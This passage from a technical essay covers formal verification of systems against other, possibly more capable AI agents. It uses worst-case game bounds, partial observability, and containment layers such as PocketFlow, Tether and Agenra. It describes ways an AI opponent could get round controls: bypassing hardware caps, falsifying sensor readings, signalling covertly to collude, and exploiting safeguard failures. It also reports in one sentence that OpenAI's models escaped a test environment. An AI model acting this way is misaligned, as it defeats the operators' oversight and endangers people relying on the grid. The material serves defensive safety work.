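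An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, can use the oracle to choose the better one. Let $u(0)$ and $u(1)$ be their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program $E$ that simulates the consequences of both actions and returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}.$$

The probability that $E$ returns 1 is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks the oracle whether it is above 1/2 and takes the answer as its action. The simulated world can contain other agents that choose in the same way. No agent gets stuck in an endless simulation, because each one calls the oracle only once.

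In the north–south game, let action 1 mean "north" for both sides, and give the winner a utility of 1 and the loser 0. If the opponent attacks the north with probability $s$, the controller's program returns 1 with probability $s$. If the controller guards the north with probability $r$, the opponent's program returns 1 with probability $1-r$. Suppose $s$ were above 1/2. The oracle would send the controller north for certain, so $r=1$. The opponent's program would then return 1 with probability 0, so the oracle would send the opponent south and $s$ would be 0, a contradiction. A value of $s$ below 1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way, so $s=1/2$. If $r$ were not 1/2, the oracle would send the opponent to one side for certain, so $r=1/2$ as well. The two agents play the equilibrium, and the randomness comes from the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind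 play a Nash equilibrium in any such game.

### Classes that contain their own best responses

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to give the first formal solution to the grain of truth problem. Their class $\Sigma$ contains every policy that a program can carry out with access to one fixed reflective oracle, including all ordinary computable policies. Some programs never return an action, and no general method can identify them all. The oracle assigns the probability that these programs leave unassigned to actions, so every program yields a proper policy.

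Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues filled gaps in that solution in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024). They construct a policy in $\Sigma$ that acts as a prior over $\Sigma$, because for each member of $\Sigma$, it gives every sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that member gives. Computing a best response to this prior requires only expected utilities and a call to the oracle to settle ties, so the best response is also in $\Sigma$. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, Bayesian players in a known repeated game therefore come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium.

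If the players don't know the game either, Bayesian agents may avoid exploring because a wrong step could do permanent harm, and so never discover better policies. Both papers therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts on it for a while and then draws again. For any computable game and any margin $\varepsilon$, the probability that such an agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response tends to 1.

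The result doesn't contradict either impossibility theorem. One policy in $\Sigma$ does the opposite, in period $t$, of what program $t$ on a list of all programs would do. Every deterministic policy in $\Sigma$ is on the list, so it eventually takes an action that this contrary policy would never take. The class therefore lacks one of the deterministic counterparts that Nachbar's diversity condition requires. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply here because the payoffs must be computable, which rules out perturbing them by arbitrary real numbers, and because the oracle can influence the values of two actions enough to make them exactly equal.

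All of this depends on the agents sharing one oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and each equilibrium of a game corresponds to at least one, so agents that consult different oracles may expect different equilibria. Wyeth and colleagues concede that this assumption is hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The same reasoning might apply to copies of one AI system, but an opponent has no reason to use the same oracle.

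To handle copies, Meulemans and colleagues instead give the agent beliefs about whole "universes" that include the agent itself, so it predicts its own actions along with its observations. A standard Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own policy as separate. A self-predicting agent's actions can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. When two copies play the prisoner's dilemma, standard game theory recommends defection, but a self-predicting agent that recognizes the resemblance expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates.

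Meulemans and colleagues build an alternative to reflective oracles, the Reflective Universal Inductor, to stop the regress of mutual prediction. Its hypotheses include all computable universes. They prove that agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate equilibrium in which each policy is a best response to the agent's own beliefs, including beliefs about its resemblance to others. The prior favors universes with short descriptions, and a universe of similar agents has a shorter description than one of dissimilar agents, so these agents are initially inclined to expect others to resemble them.

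### What a verifier can use

These results show that agents can consistently predict others as capable as themselves. They are not enough for a verifier, which has to issue a certificate after a finite amount of work. The policies in these constructions are only *limit-computable*, which means a program can produce approximations that converge to the right probability, but nobody can tell in general how close the current one is. An estimate of the failure probability might stay at 0.001 for a billion steps and then move to 0.9, so the verifier has no sound bound to certify, however long it waits.

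Small problems are an exception. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to find consistent oracle answers by solving an ordinary finite game, provided the programs involved query the oracle only with questions from a finite set, a bounded number of times each. A modeler could do this for a few agents with known programs and goals, but the result holds only if the real agents choose in the way the model assumes.

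The convergence theorems have a similar limitation. They promise that forecasts will be accurate after some time, without giving a date. Bayesian prediction does come with one explicit number, a limit on the total error over all time. Let $w$ be the prior weight on the other agent's true policy. In period $t$, let $p_t(a)$ be the true probability of action $a$ and $q_t(a)$ the forecast. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_a p_t(a)\ln\frac{p_t(a)}{q_t(a)}\right]\le\ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

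In the proof, the forecaster's overall probability for a sequence of actions is a weighted average over policies. If the true policy has weight $w$, this average is at least $w$ times the probability under the true policy. The logarithm of the ratio of the true policy's probability to the forecaster's is therefore at most $\ln(1/w)$, and it equals the sum of the errors in each period.

If the true policy has a prior weight of $2^{-50}$, as it might if its shortest description were fifty bits long, the total error is at most $50\ln 2$, or about 35 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Over a million periods, the typical gap between the forecast and the true probability of a swing is therefore at most about 0.004.

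A low average error doesn't help much if a single failure is enough to cause harm. If an agent is certain to take an action that the forecast gave probability $q$, the error in that period is $\ln(1/q)$. The table shows how many times an error of each size can occur before the total reaches the 35 nats.

| Forecast probability of what the agent does | Error in nats | Most times this can happen |
|---|---|---|
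| 0.5 | 0.7 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 15 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 5 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 13.8 | 2 |
| $10^{-15}$ | 34.5 | 1 |

So the bound allows an agent to take, once and at any time, an action that the forecast gave a probability of $10^{-15}$. *The speed of rational learning* (1999) shows that forecasts approach the truth at a rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$, but only "with density one", so exceptions can continue forever as long as they become increasingly rare.

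An opponent can choose when to depart from its past behavior. For example, after 999 quiet days, only two policies might still fit a battery's record. One never swings against the grid and has a prior weight of $2^{-40}$. The other behaves identically until day 1,000, then swings, and has a prior weight of $2^{-50}$. Because the two agree on every recorded day, the record can't distinguish them, and the forecast probability of a swing on day 1,000 is $1/1025$, or about 0.001. If the second policy is the true one, the real probability is 1. The forecaster makes this error even though it has followed Bayes' rule exactly and had the true policy among its hypotheses from the start. Its log loss for that day is 6.9 nats, well within the limit.

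A modeler might try to turn the prior weight into a sound bound on failure. Since the true policy $\sigma^*$ has weight $w$ in the average,

$$F(\pi,\sigma^*)\le\frac{1}{w}\sum_{\sigma\in\Sigma}w(\sigma)\,F(\pi,\sigma).$$

With $w=2^{-50}$, the bound is less than 1 only if the average failure probability on the right is below about $9\times10^{-16}$. The bound is vacuous if $\Sigma$ contains a policy that is sure to cause a failure and has at least as much weight as the true one. A class with a grain of truth must be rich, and a rich class usually contains policies that are sure to cause a failure. The modeler can give them tiny weights, but that amounts to assuming that the opponent is harmless. *Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests infra-Bayesianism, which works with sets of distributions, as a possible solution to the grain of truth problem, because it lets agents have partial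 models.

Learned forecasts of equally capable agents can still support specifications about long-run averages, such as the yearly cost of balancing the grid, because a few bad days barely change them. For a specification that forbids even one blackout, the controller in the north–south game does better without a forecast. If it tosses a fair coin to decide which half to guard, it guards the attacked half with probability 1/2 against every opponent policy, as long as the opponent can't see or predict the toss. The agents with reflective oracles reach the same probability, but a verifier can check the coin-toss strategy with a one-line proof.

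## Treating another AI as able to choose any action

The one-line proof for the coin-toss strategy covers only a single attack. Over many periods, an opponent can use early moves to weaken the system before later ones, and a proof has to cover every such plan. The standard approach is to model this as a game.

### The worst-case recursion

A *stochastic game* has a set of states, a list of actions for each player in each state, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state once every player has acted. In a concurrent game, the players act at the same time without seeing one another's choices. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) gives an example of a guarantee such a model can support: a drone reaches its target safely with probability at least 0.95, whatever other aircraft do.

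Once the developers have fixed the verified system's policy $\pi$, only the other agents have choices left. Let $b$ be a joint action, which consists of one action for each of them, and let $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$ be the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the verified system does $a$ and the others do $b$. Write $V_k(s)$ for the highest probability of failure within the next $k$ steps. Then

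$$V_k(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a failed state,}\\[4pt] \displaystyle\max_{b}\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{k-1}(s') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $V_0(s)=0$ in every state that has not failed. In words, the others pick the joint action that makes the expected failure probability at the next state as high as possible. If $\pi$ has a memory, the modeler counts its contents as part of the state.

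Suppose an opponent commands five of the ten batteries and the other five stay idle. The controller has 100 MW of reserve and always releases what it has. The example has four states, and its numbers are again invented.

- **Full.** If all five batteries swing, the reserve covers them. It recharges before the next period with probability 0.9, and otherwise it is low.
- **Low.** A full-strength swing causes a blackout with probability 0.5. If it doesn't, the grid operator disconnects the batteries for good. A gentle swing causes a blackout with probability 0.1 and otherwise keeps the reserve low. If the batteries stay quiet, the reserve recharges.
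- **Disconnected** and **failed.** Both are final.

With one period left, the opponent's best option in the low state is the full-strength swing, so $V_1(\text{low})=0.5$. With two periods left, a gentle swing followed by a full-strength one does better, since $0.1+0.9\times0.5=0.55$. From a full reserve, $V_2(\text{full})=0.9\times0+0.1\times0.5=0.05$. Further steps give the following bounds.

| Periods left | Bound from a low reserve | Bound from a full reserve |
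|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| 24 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 100 | above 0.9999 | 0.9998 |

The worst plan from a full reserve is to swing all five batteries until the reserve runs low, then swing them gently until the last period, then swing them at full strength. A modeler who assumed that the opponent attacks at full strength as soon as the reserve is low would have put the risk over 24 periods at 0.46 instead of 0.80. Computing the maximum risk produces the worst plan, so nobody has to think of it beforehand. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), a survey of this kind of verification, describes an early security study that used this approach to generate optimal attacks on an interface that handles PINs. The attacks were unexpected sequences of requests that reveal the PIN.

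A bound of 0.80 can also lead the operator to a better design. If the operator disconnected the batteries as soon as the reserve failed to recharge, the opponent would never move in the low state, so the bound would be 0 over any number of periods.

Real models are much larger. Ten batteries, each with ten charge levels, have $10^{10}$ combined states. If each battery can either swing or stay quiet, there are 1,024 joint actions. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that used several models with more than $10^{10}$ states, although those models included only chance and no choices.

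### Where capability enters

The recursion doesn't depend on how intelligent the other agents are. Suppose that no policy can raise the probability of failure above $V_{k-1}(s')$ from any next state $s'$. However an agent reasons, in the current period it either takes one of the listed actions or chooses randomly among them. Each joint action leads to failure with probability at most $V_k(s)$, and an average of such probabilities can't exceed the largest of them. By induction, $V_k(s)$ bounds the probability of failure under every policy, including policies with unlimited memory and uncomputable ones. The bound therefore covers the agents with reflective oracles, and the modeler doesn't need to have included their policies in any prior.

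The bound is also tight, because a very simple program can attain it by following a precomputed table of the worst action for each state and number of periods left. If the set of actions and the dynamics are fixed, a superintelligent opponent can therefore do no more damage than this program.

So a more capable agent can exceed the bound only by taking an action that the model omits or causing an effect that $P$ omits. In the example, an opponent that breaks into a sixth battery can swing 120 MW, which makes the bound 1 after a single period. An opponent that falsifies the controller's charge readings might be able to move the reserve from full to low at any time, which would raise the 24-period bound from 0.80 to 0.95. A world model written before July 2026 could easily have omitted the unknown software flaw through which OpenAI's models escaped their test environment.

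If the model assumes another AI agent can choose any action, the modeler has to find out which devices the agent can reach and what each command to them can do, rather than what the agent will want or how well it plans. These questions are still hard, but engineers can investigate them without a theory of the agent's mind. They can also reduce the actions available to the agent with measures such as verified software boundaries.

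Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe a growing practice of treating an AI model as an untrusted component and placing fixed controls around it. They warn that if the safeguard is itself an AI model that correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1%. How much that 1% matters depends on why the safeguard fails. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 0.95. If certain inputs always get through, an opponent that can find one succeeds on the first attempt, so a worst-case model has to include that input as an available action.

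The modeler may also be unsure of the probabilities in $P$. He and Parker let each probability lie in an interval and add a player called nature, which picks the values least favorable to the verified system. Nature and the opponent have the same objective, so the verifier can merge them into one player. If the chance that the reserve fails to recharge lies between 0.05 and 0.2 instead of at 0.1, the 24-period bound rises from 0.80 to 0.91. The modeler still has to decide which transitions are impossible, because the method requires every other transition to have a probability above zero. If nobody knows whether an effect is possible, the modeler can add it as an extra action for the opponent.

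### Information, coalitions and time

In the recursion, the maximum stands outside the sum over $a$, so the others choose $b$ before they learn what the verified system is doing. If they can see its action first, the maximum moves inside:

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\max_{b}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{k-1}(s').$$

For the coin-toss strategy in the north–south game, this raises the bound from 1/2 to 1.

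A modeler can make this change by accident. Many formal models contain a *scheduler*, a function that settles every nondeterministic choice. By the standard definition, its choices can depend on the whole history, including random draws that are supposed to be private. *Making Random Choices Invisible to the Scheduler* (Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2007) compares two processes that an outsider should not be able to tell apart. The first receives a 0 or a 1 and then decides at random which of the two it will accept. The second makes the random decision before it receives the value. The first process accepts with probability at most 1/2. For the second, the scheduler can use the draw to select the matching value, which raises the probability to 1.

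Similarly, a modeler who writes the controller's coin toss as a separate step before the attack lets the attacker see the result, and may get a bound of 1 for a strategy whose real worst case is 1/2. The higher bound is still sound, since giving the other agents more information can't lower the maximum. It is also the right bound if an opponent may have compromised the random number generator.

The maximum over joint actions also treats all the other agents as one coalition with shared information, which makes verification simpler. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) explains that PRISM-games, a program that checks such models, essentially reduces questions about coalitions to two-player games. But assuming that the agents share information can be very pessimistic. Suppose the reserve is low in half of all periods, at random, and only one company's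 system can see when. Another company's system controls the batteries. If it swings while the reserve is low, it causes a blackout, and if it swings at any other time, the operator disconnects it. If the first system can signal to the second, they cause a blackout within ten periods with probability 0.999. If it can't, the second system has to guess, and the probability is 0.5.

A modeler who uses the lower figure has to be sure that the two systems cannot communicate. The first system might, for example, signal by switching its own equipment on and off. Agents can also coordinate without messages if they agreed on a plan beforehand. In the north–south game, two opponents that have already agreed to attack the north need no further contact.

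The horizon often changes the bound more than anything else. In the four-state example, the bound from a full reserve is 0.05 over two periods and close to 1 over a hundred. Against the coin-toss strategy, at least one of ten attacks succeeds with probability 0.999. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This lowers the bound in each certificate, but the risk still accumulates across renewals. Twelve two-period certificates in a row, each starting from a full reserve, allow a total failure probability of 0.46. Time limits help by giving the operator a chance to stop, so the operator has to be willing to refuse renewal when the reserve is low.

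### Computing the bound when opponents have a partial view

Withholding information from an opponent can lower the true worst case, but it can also make the worst case impossible to compute. Computer scientists study this problem with partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which a single decision-maker acts on incomplete observations of the state. When the verified policy is fixed, a coalition with a limited view of the grid is such a decision-maker, trying to reach a failed state.

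*Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) summarizes how hard it is to compute a decision-maker's highest probability of ever reaching a target. If the decision-maker sees the full state, an algorithm can compute this probability in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. With a partial view and a fixed number of steps, the corresponding problem is PSPACE-complete, and all known algorithms take exponential time on the hardest cases. With a partial view and no limit on steps, no algorithm can determine for every model whether the highest probability is above 2/3 or below 1/3, even when it is guaranteed to be one or the other.

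Limiting the opponent to finite memory doesn't make the problem decidable. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) points out that the same undecidability results hold, because finite memory is already enough for objectives of this type.

Opponents that can't share their observations are even harder to analyze. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that planning for two or more agents with separate observations is NEXP-complete, even over a fixed number of steps, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Giro and D'Argenio, in *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited*, find that standard tools overestimate the worst case when components share little information. But according to the paper's title, the true value is "Neither Decidable Nor Approximable" when each component may use only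 what it has observed.

A verifier can respond by computing a bound for an opponent stronger than the real one. If the model lets the coalition see everything, the recursion applies and its result is sound but pessimistic, as in the signaling example. Fijalkow and colleagues mention two widely used verification programs, PRISM and Storm, that do better by computing sound lower and upper bounds for opponents with a partial view, although the two bounds are not guaranteed to meet. *Distributed probabilistic input/output automata*, by Giro and D'Argenio, describes a way to tighten the bounds for separate agents by repeatedly running standard tools on a refined model.

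A verifier can also approximate the true value in some special cases. Fijalkow and colleagues prove this for POMDPs in which a decision-maker who knows the current state can always work out the next one from its action and observation. For example, suppose the operator installs one of two control programs at random and never changes it, and the opponent sees everything except this choice. The opponent can learn about which program is running over time, and it never loses what it has learned. In *Revealing POMDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) show that an exponential-time algorithm exists for another class, in which the decision-maker is certain to learn the full state eventually.

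The verified system's own partial information causes less trouble if its policy already exists. A controller with poor sensors and a finite memory is another $\pi$, so the recursion handles it. Finding such a policy is harder. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2014), in *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies*, study a player with a partial view against an opponent with a full one, under a broad class of long-run requirements. Whether the player has a strategy that succeeds with probability 1 is undecidable in general, but an exponential-time algorithm can decide it if the strategy must use finite memory.

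### Opponents with unknown goals

One argument for assuming the worst case is that no other assumption is safe when an agent is stronger than the modeler and has unknown goals. The modeler can't count on a stronger agent to miss a harmful plan, or on an agent with unknown goals to reject it. This is a reply to people who might object that the worst case is too gloomy, since few agents devote themselves to causing blackouts.

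For any deterministic policy $\sigma$, an agent could have a utility function that equals 1 if it always follows $\sigma$ and 0 otherwise. A perfectly rational agent with this utility function follows $\sigma$. So a modeler who rules out no goals can't rule out any deterministic policy by assuming that the agent is rational. Some deterministic policy attains the worst case in the recursion, so assuming rationality doesn't lower the bound.

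The agent in this argument has a contrived goal. A modeler may reasonably judge such goals improbable, but a bound that relies on that judgment could be wrong if the judgment is wrong. More ordinary goals are no safeguard either, given Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem about indifferent agents.

The argument covers only the agent's choices, though, not its abilities. Limits on the agent's equipment, access or computation can still lower the bound, whatever the agent wants. The argument also applies only to sound guarantees. For an operator who has to choose between two sites that both have a bound of 1, rough probabilities are better than nothing, as long as nobody presents them as a proof.

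### Assuming a goal and an equilibrium

A modeler who knows something about the other agents' goals can try to use that knowledge. In *Rational Synthesis*, Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig (2009) observe that the agents a system meets often have goals other than making it fail. Their method takes those goals as input and produces a system and a suggested strategy for each agent, chosen so that no agent has an incentive to deviate. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) adds the practical point that people can often identify a sophisticated robot's overall goals even when they can't build a detailed model of its behavior.

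Checking that a property holds is usually harder when we assume all agents play an equilibrium than when we assume the worst case. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) studies the equilibrium case. For specifications in linear temporal logic, a standard language for requirements over time, the main problems are complete for doubly exponential time, whereas ordinary verification needs only polynomial space. Some cases can be solved in polynomial time if the specification language is restricted.

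A wrong guess about the goal is a more serious problem than slow computation. Suppose the controller can keep its reserve or sell it, and another company's battery system can stay quiet or swing. A blackout happens only if the controller sells and the battery system swings. The payoffs below are invented, and the battery system's assumed and actual payoffs differ in only one case.

| Controller | Battery system | Blackout | Controller's payoff | Battery system's assumed payoff | Battery system's actual payoff |
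|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Quiet | No | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Keeps | Swings | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sells | Quiet | No | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Sells | Swings | Yes | −100 | 1 | 5 |

Under the assumed payoffs, the battery system always does better by staying quiet, so in the only equilibrium the controller sells and the battery system stays quiet. The verifier certifies a failure probability of 0. In reality, the battery's owner profits from the high prices that follow a blackout, so the battery system swings as soon as the controller sells, and the failure probability is 1. A controller that keeps its reserve gives up 2 units of profit and has a failure probability of 0 whatever the battery system's payoffs are.

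Even a correct guess may not support the guarantee. With the actual payoffs, both systems choose at random in the only equilibrium. The controller sells with probability 1/4 and the battery system swings with probability 2/103, so the probability of a blackout is about 0.005. But when the controller plays this way, the battery system's average payoff is the same for either action, so it has no incentive to keep to 2/103. If it always swings, the probability of a blackout is 1/4.

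Equilibrium assumptions are harmless when the players' interests are directly opposed, because the controller's equilibrium strategy then guarantees its result against every opponent policy, as the coin toss does. When interests overlap only partly, small errors in the model can matter a great deal. He and Parker show that if transition probabilities are uncertain, there may be no set of strategies that is an equilibrium for every possible value, even though each value has an equilibrium of its own.

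### The dispute over sound overapproximation

Letting other agents take any listed action is a sound way to model their choices, but the list and the rule $P$ must also be sound. Critics doubt that anyone can achieve this for the real world without making the guarantee vacuous.

Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper that named the approach, argues that it is possible because a model can be accurate without being exact, for instance by giving only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature. To show that a virus can't infect humans, Ammann proposes checking each protein it codes for against each protein on the surface of human cells, and clearing the virus only if no pair could let it in. Because this test overapproximates which viruses can infect humans, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann limits the claim to fields that science understands well, such as electricity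 grids and supply chains, and doesn't think the approach suits chatbots.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper took shape, called the claim that non-vacuous sound overapproximations are feasible "risible". Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but turn to near-future AI in general when arguing that guarantees are needed. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a real guarantee would make the monitoring in operation that Ammann recommends pointless, and asks for a demonstration.

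The objection to monitoring is the weakest of these, because a monitor can check whether the world model behind the guarantee still holds. The objection about scope is much stronger, especially when the world contains other capable AI systems, because they can turn a closed domain into an open one. A grid model may describe every battery correctly and still omit an AI system that phones an operator and persuades them to open a circuit breaker. In the virus example, an opponent who knows the test can look for a kind of harm that doesn't depend on a viral protein entering a cell.

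Ammann's reply partly depends on limiting the approach to AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. In the game, this means assuming that $P$ already contains every effect the other agents could find. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. That may well be true, but the dangerous system could have such a model when the verifier doesn't.

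Ammann's argument is stronger when the specification is narrow. For a controller with 200 MW of reserve, an engineer can check the assumptions behind the bound of 0 by inspecting the batteries. Hatfield-Dodds's doubt is justified for a specification that forbids blackouts from any cause, because nobody knows how to list all the causes a more capable agent could find.

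## Limiting what another AI can touch

Engineers can often limit what a more capable agent is able to do, even though they cannot predict everything it might think of. Its options depend on the *action interface*, the set of channels through which it can affect the modeled world. In the battery example, each of ten batteries can swing 20 MW against the grid and the controller holds 100 MW of reserve, so the bound is 1 if the batteries may behave in any way. If the grid operator fits each battery's connection with hardware that limits a swing to 10 MW, all ten swinging together take 100 MW, which the reserve covers. The bound then falls to 0, and it holds for every policy the batteries' software could follow.

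However, the proof needs all ten caps to work. If an opponent bypasses one, the total is $9\times10+20=110$ MW and the grid fails. A cap of 8 MW leaves some margin, since the total is 92 MW with one cap bypassed and 104 MW with two. In general, a cap of $c$ megawatts survives $k$ bypasses if

$$(10-k)\,c+20k\le100.$$

| Bypassed caps the grid must survive | Highest cap per battery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 MW |
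| 1 | 8.8 MW |
| 2 | 7.5 MW |
| 3 | 5.7 MW |
| 4 | 3.3 MW |

With five bypasses, no cap above zero is low enough. The margin also costs money, because a battery capped at 3.3 MW loses most of its commercial value. At some point, the operator would do better to buy more reserve.

The right margin depends on why caps fail. If each one fails independently with probability 0.01, at least one of the ten fails with probability 0.096 and at least two fail with probability 0.004. An 8 MW cap would then be a large improvement on a 10 MW cap. But if all ten caps share a design, an opponent who finds a flaw in one can use it on the rest and bring the total back to 200 MW. If the operator uses five designs, each on two batteries, a single flaw disables the caps on two batteries, so the cap has to be 7.5 MW. The operator also has to control new connections, because an eleventh battery with a working 10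 MW cap brings the total to 110 MW.

The grid operator can enforce these caps because it owns the connections. This matters most when a battery belongs to an opponent, who is unlikely to agree to restrict its own software.

### Containment verification

Many AI agents act only through software. A program called an agentic framework executes the AI model's output, for instance by reading a file or calling a tool. Moon and Varshney verify this framework, which they call the containment layer, but not the AI itself.

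Their proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represents the AI as a procedure with a declared return type and no body. Dafny can use only the procedure's type, so a proof must hold for every action the type allows. Verification engineers call this "havoc".

The proof then compares two machines. An abstract machine specifies how the containment layer should behave, and a concrete machine describes how it actually works. In each step, a machine starts in a state $s$, receives an action $a$ from the AI, produces an event $e$ at the boundary with the outside world, and ends in a state $s'$. If the layer refuses an action, $e$ is the event "nothing happens". Each machine has a boundary rule $B(s,a,e,s')$ that defines the acceptable steps, such as "no event changes a battery's power by more than 10 MW".

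The concrete machine *refines* the abstract one if we can pair their states, and pair their events, so that three conditions hold.

- **Start.** The two initial states form a pair.
- **Steps.** Whenever two states form a pair and the concrete machine can take a step, the abstract machine can take a step with the same action. The two events form a pair, and so do the two new states.
- **Safety.** If the abstract step obeys the abstract boundary rule, the matching concrete step obeys the concrete one.

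By Moon and Varshney's soundness theorem, if the abstract machine obeys its rule for every sequence of actions and the concrete machine refines the abstract machine, then the concrete machine obeys its own rule at every step, whatever the AI does. In the proof, the machines start as a pair, and for any sequence of actions, the condition on steps gives a matching abstract step for each concrete one. These abstract steps form a run of the abstract machine with the same actions. That run obeys the abstract rule because every run does, so by the safety condition the concrete machine obeys its rule too. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI chose its actions, so it covers AI systems that choose at random as well as those that plan.

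The theorem rules out certain events, but a permitted event can still do harm. To prove "no blackout" from "no event above 10 MW", the verifier needs a world model that includes the number of batteries and the size of the reserve. Containment verification reduces the number of actions over which the worst-case recursion takes its maximum.

The things people still have to trust without proof include the boundary rule, the pairings of states and events, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and a small piece of code that passes the AI's output to the layer. They also have to trust that real effects correspond to modeled events. They don't have to trust the AI model, its training or its prompt. Moon and Varshney see two ways for a deployed system to fail after a successful proof. An effect could bypass the modeled interface, or the boundary rule could omit something that the people who wrote it wanted.

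### The PocketFlow test

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building AI agents, with four types of action. The boundary rule lets an agent read files only inside one folder, call only approved tools, and take at most a fixed number of steps. Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them.

In four runs on two sample agents, Dafny completed every required proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. Writing the specifications and proofs took 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) per run. The researchers then sent the compiled program a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

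These are good results for a small case. Wider interfaces need more proof cases, and Moon and Varshney leave larger frameworks such as LangChain to future work.

The test also produced a proof that protected nothing. One sample agent reads documents from an approved list, but the researchers' specification template had fields only for files and tools. The model that wrote the boundary rule normally wasn't given the agent's code, and it used the tool field for documents. When the researchers gave it the code, it left the tool field empty because documents matched no field in the template. The rule "every tool call is on the approved list" was then true only because the record contained no tool calls, and the documents went unchecked. The proof succeeded and the specification passed all three automatic quality tests, so neither result revealed that the guarantee was vacuous.

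### Every effect has to pass through the interface

The theorem applies to the real world only if every external effect available to the agent passes through the interface and appears in the model as an event. Moon and Varshney assume this without proving it and call it *effect exclusivity*. The theorem does not cover direct network access, operating system bugs or hardware faults, so Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, although engineers usually audit sandboxes rather than prove them correct. As a warning, they cite a Linux kernel flaw that went undiscovered for nearly a decade.

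Security engineers have a similar requirement called complete mediation. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) lists it as one of seven assumptions behind machine-checked theorems about AI agents. Another is that an attacker cannot see the internal state of the monitor that approves the agent's requests. A third is that an attacker cannot write to any source the system trusts, which rules out trusting a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers. Such a list is useful to someone building a world model because engineers can inspect each assumption.

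Effect exclusivity is easier to achieve when the interface is narrow, but many useful agents need a command line, which lets them run almost any program. Moon and Varshney warn that when an interface includes a command line, the guarantee is only as strong as the restrictions on that command line.

In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) try to supply those restrictions. Their system runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and translates what the command does into 11 types of abstract action, such as "copy" and "upload". It keeps the changes only if a set of rules allows all of them. The rules are written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and track where sensitive data goes. If an agent copies a confidential inventory into a public report, the report becomes confidential too, and an upload command that worked before the copy no longer works.

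Tether can't always trace what a program did with the data it read, so it counts every flow that might have happened. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data from the first as having passed to the second. Sistla and colleagues tested it on 344 attacks and 1,590 harmless runs from two benchmarks. It blocked every attack within its scope, and it wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. Attacks were out of scope if they involved systems that Tether cannot trace, such as databases, or if they broke no rule about the flow of data. Tether can block all contact with untraceable systems, but this makes it somewhat less useful.

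The perfect score is weaker evidence than a proof. Even if all 344 attacks had been in scope and independent, the $3/N$ rule would only put the miss rate below about 0.9%, and an opponent who had studied Tether would choose its attacks differently. The Lean proofs about the rules don't have this weakness, but they assume that Tether has translated each command correctly.

An interface can also limit how often an agent acts. In the earlier example of an opponent with five batteries, the bound from a full reserve was 0.9998 over 100 periods. If the interface lets this opponent swing in at most three periods, the bound stays at 0.10 however long the certificate lasts, because idle periods don't help the opponent.

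*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a verified program that enforces quotas on an AI agent's use of tools. The program deducts each use before the tool runs, so failed attempts count. The paper also shows that small revisions to permissions can have unintended effects. For example, if an agent has one permission to delete file B and another to delete file A, each valid once, widening the first to cover either file lets the agent delete A twice. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 revisions to test whether their checks could identify those that keep every legitimate workflow intact. The checks approved all 21 that do and none of the other 30. But a revision that keeps every workflow can still be unsafe. For example, raising a quota can permit a second email where the task allowed only one. The verifier therefore has to recompute the worst case whenever someone changes the interface.

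### Limits built into hardware

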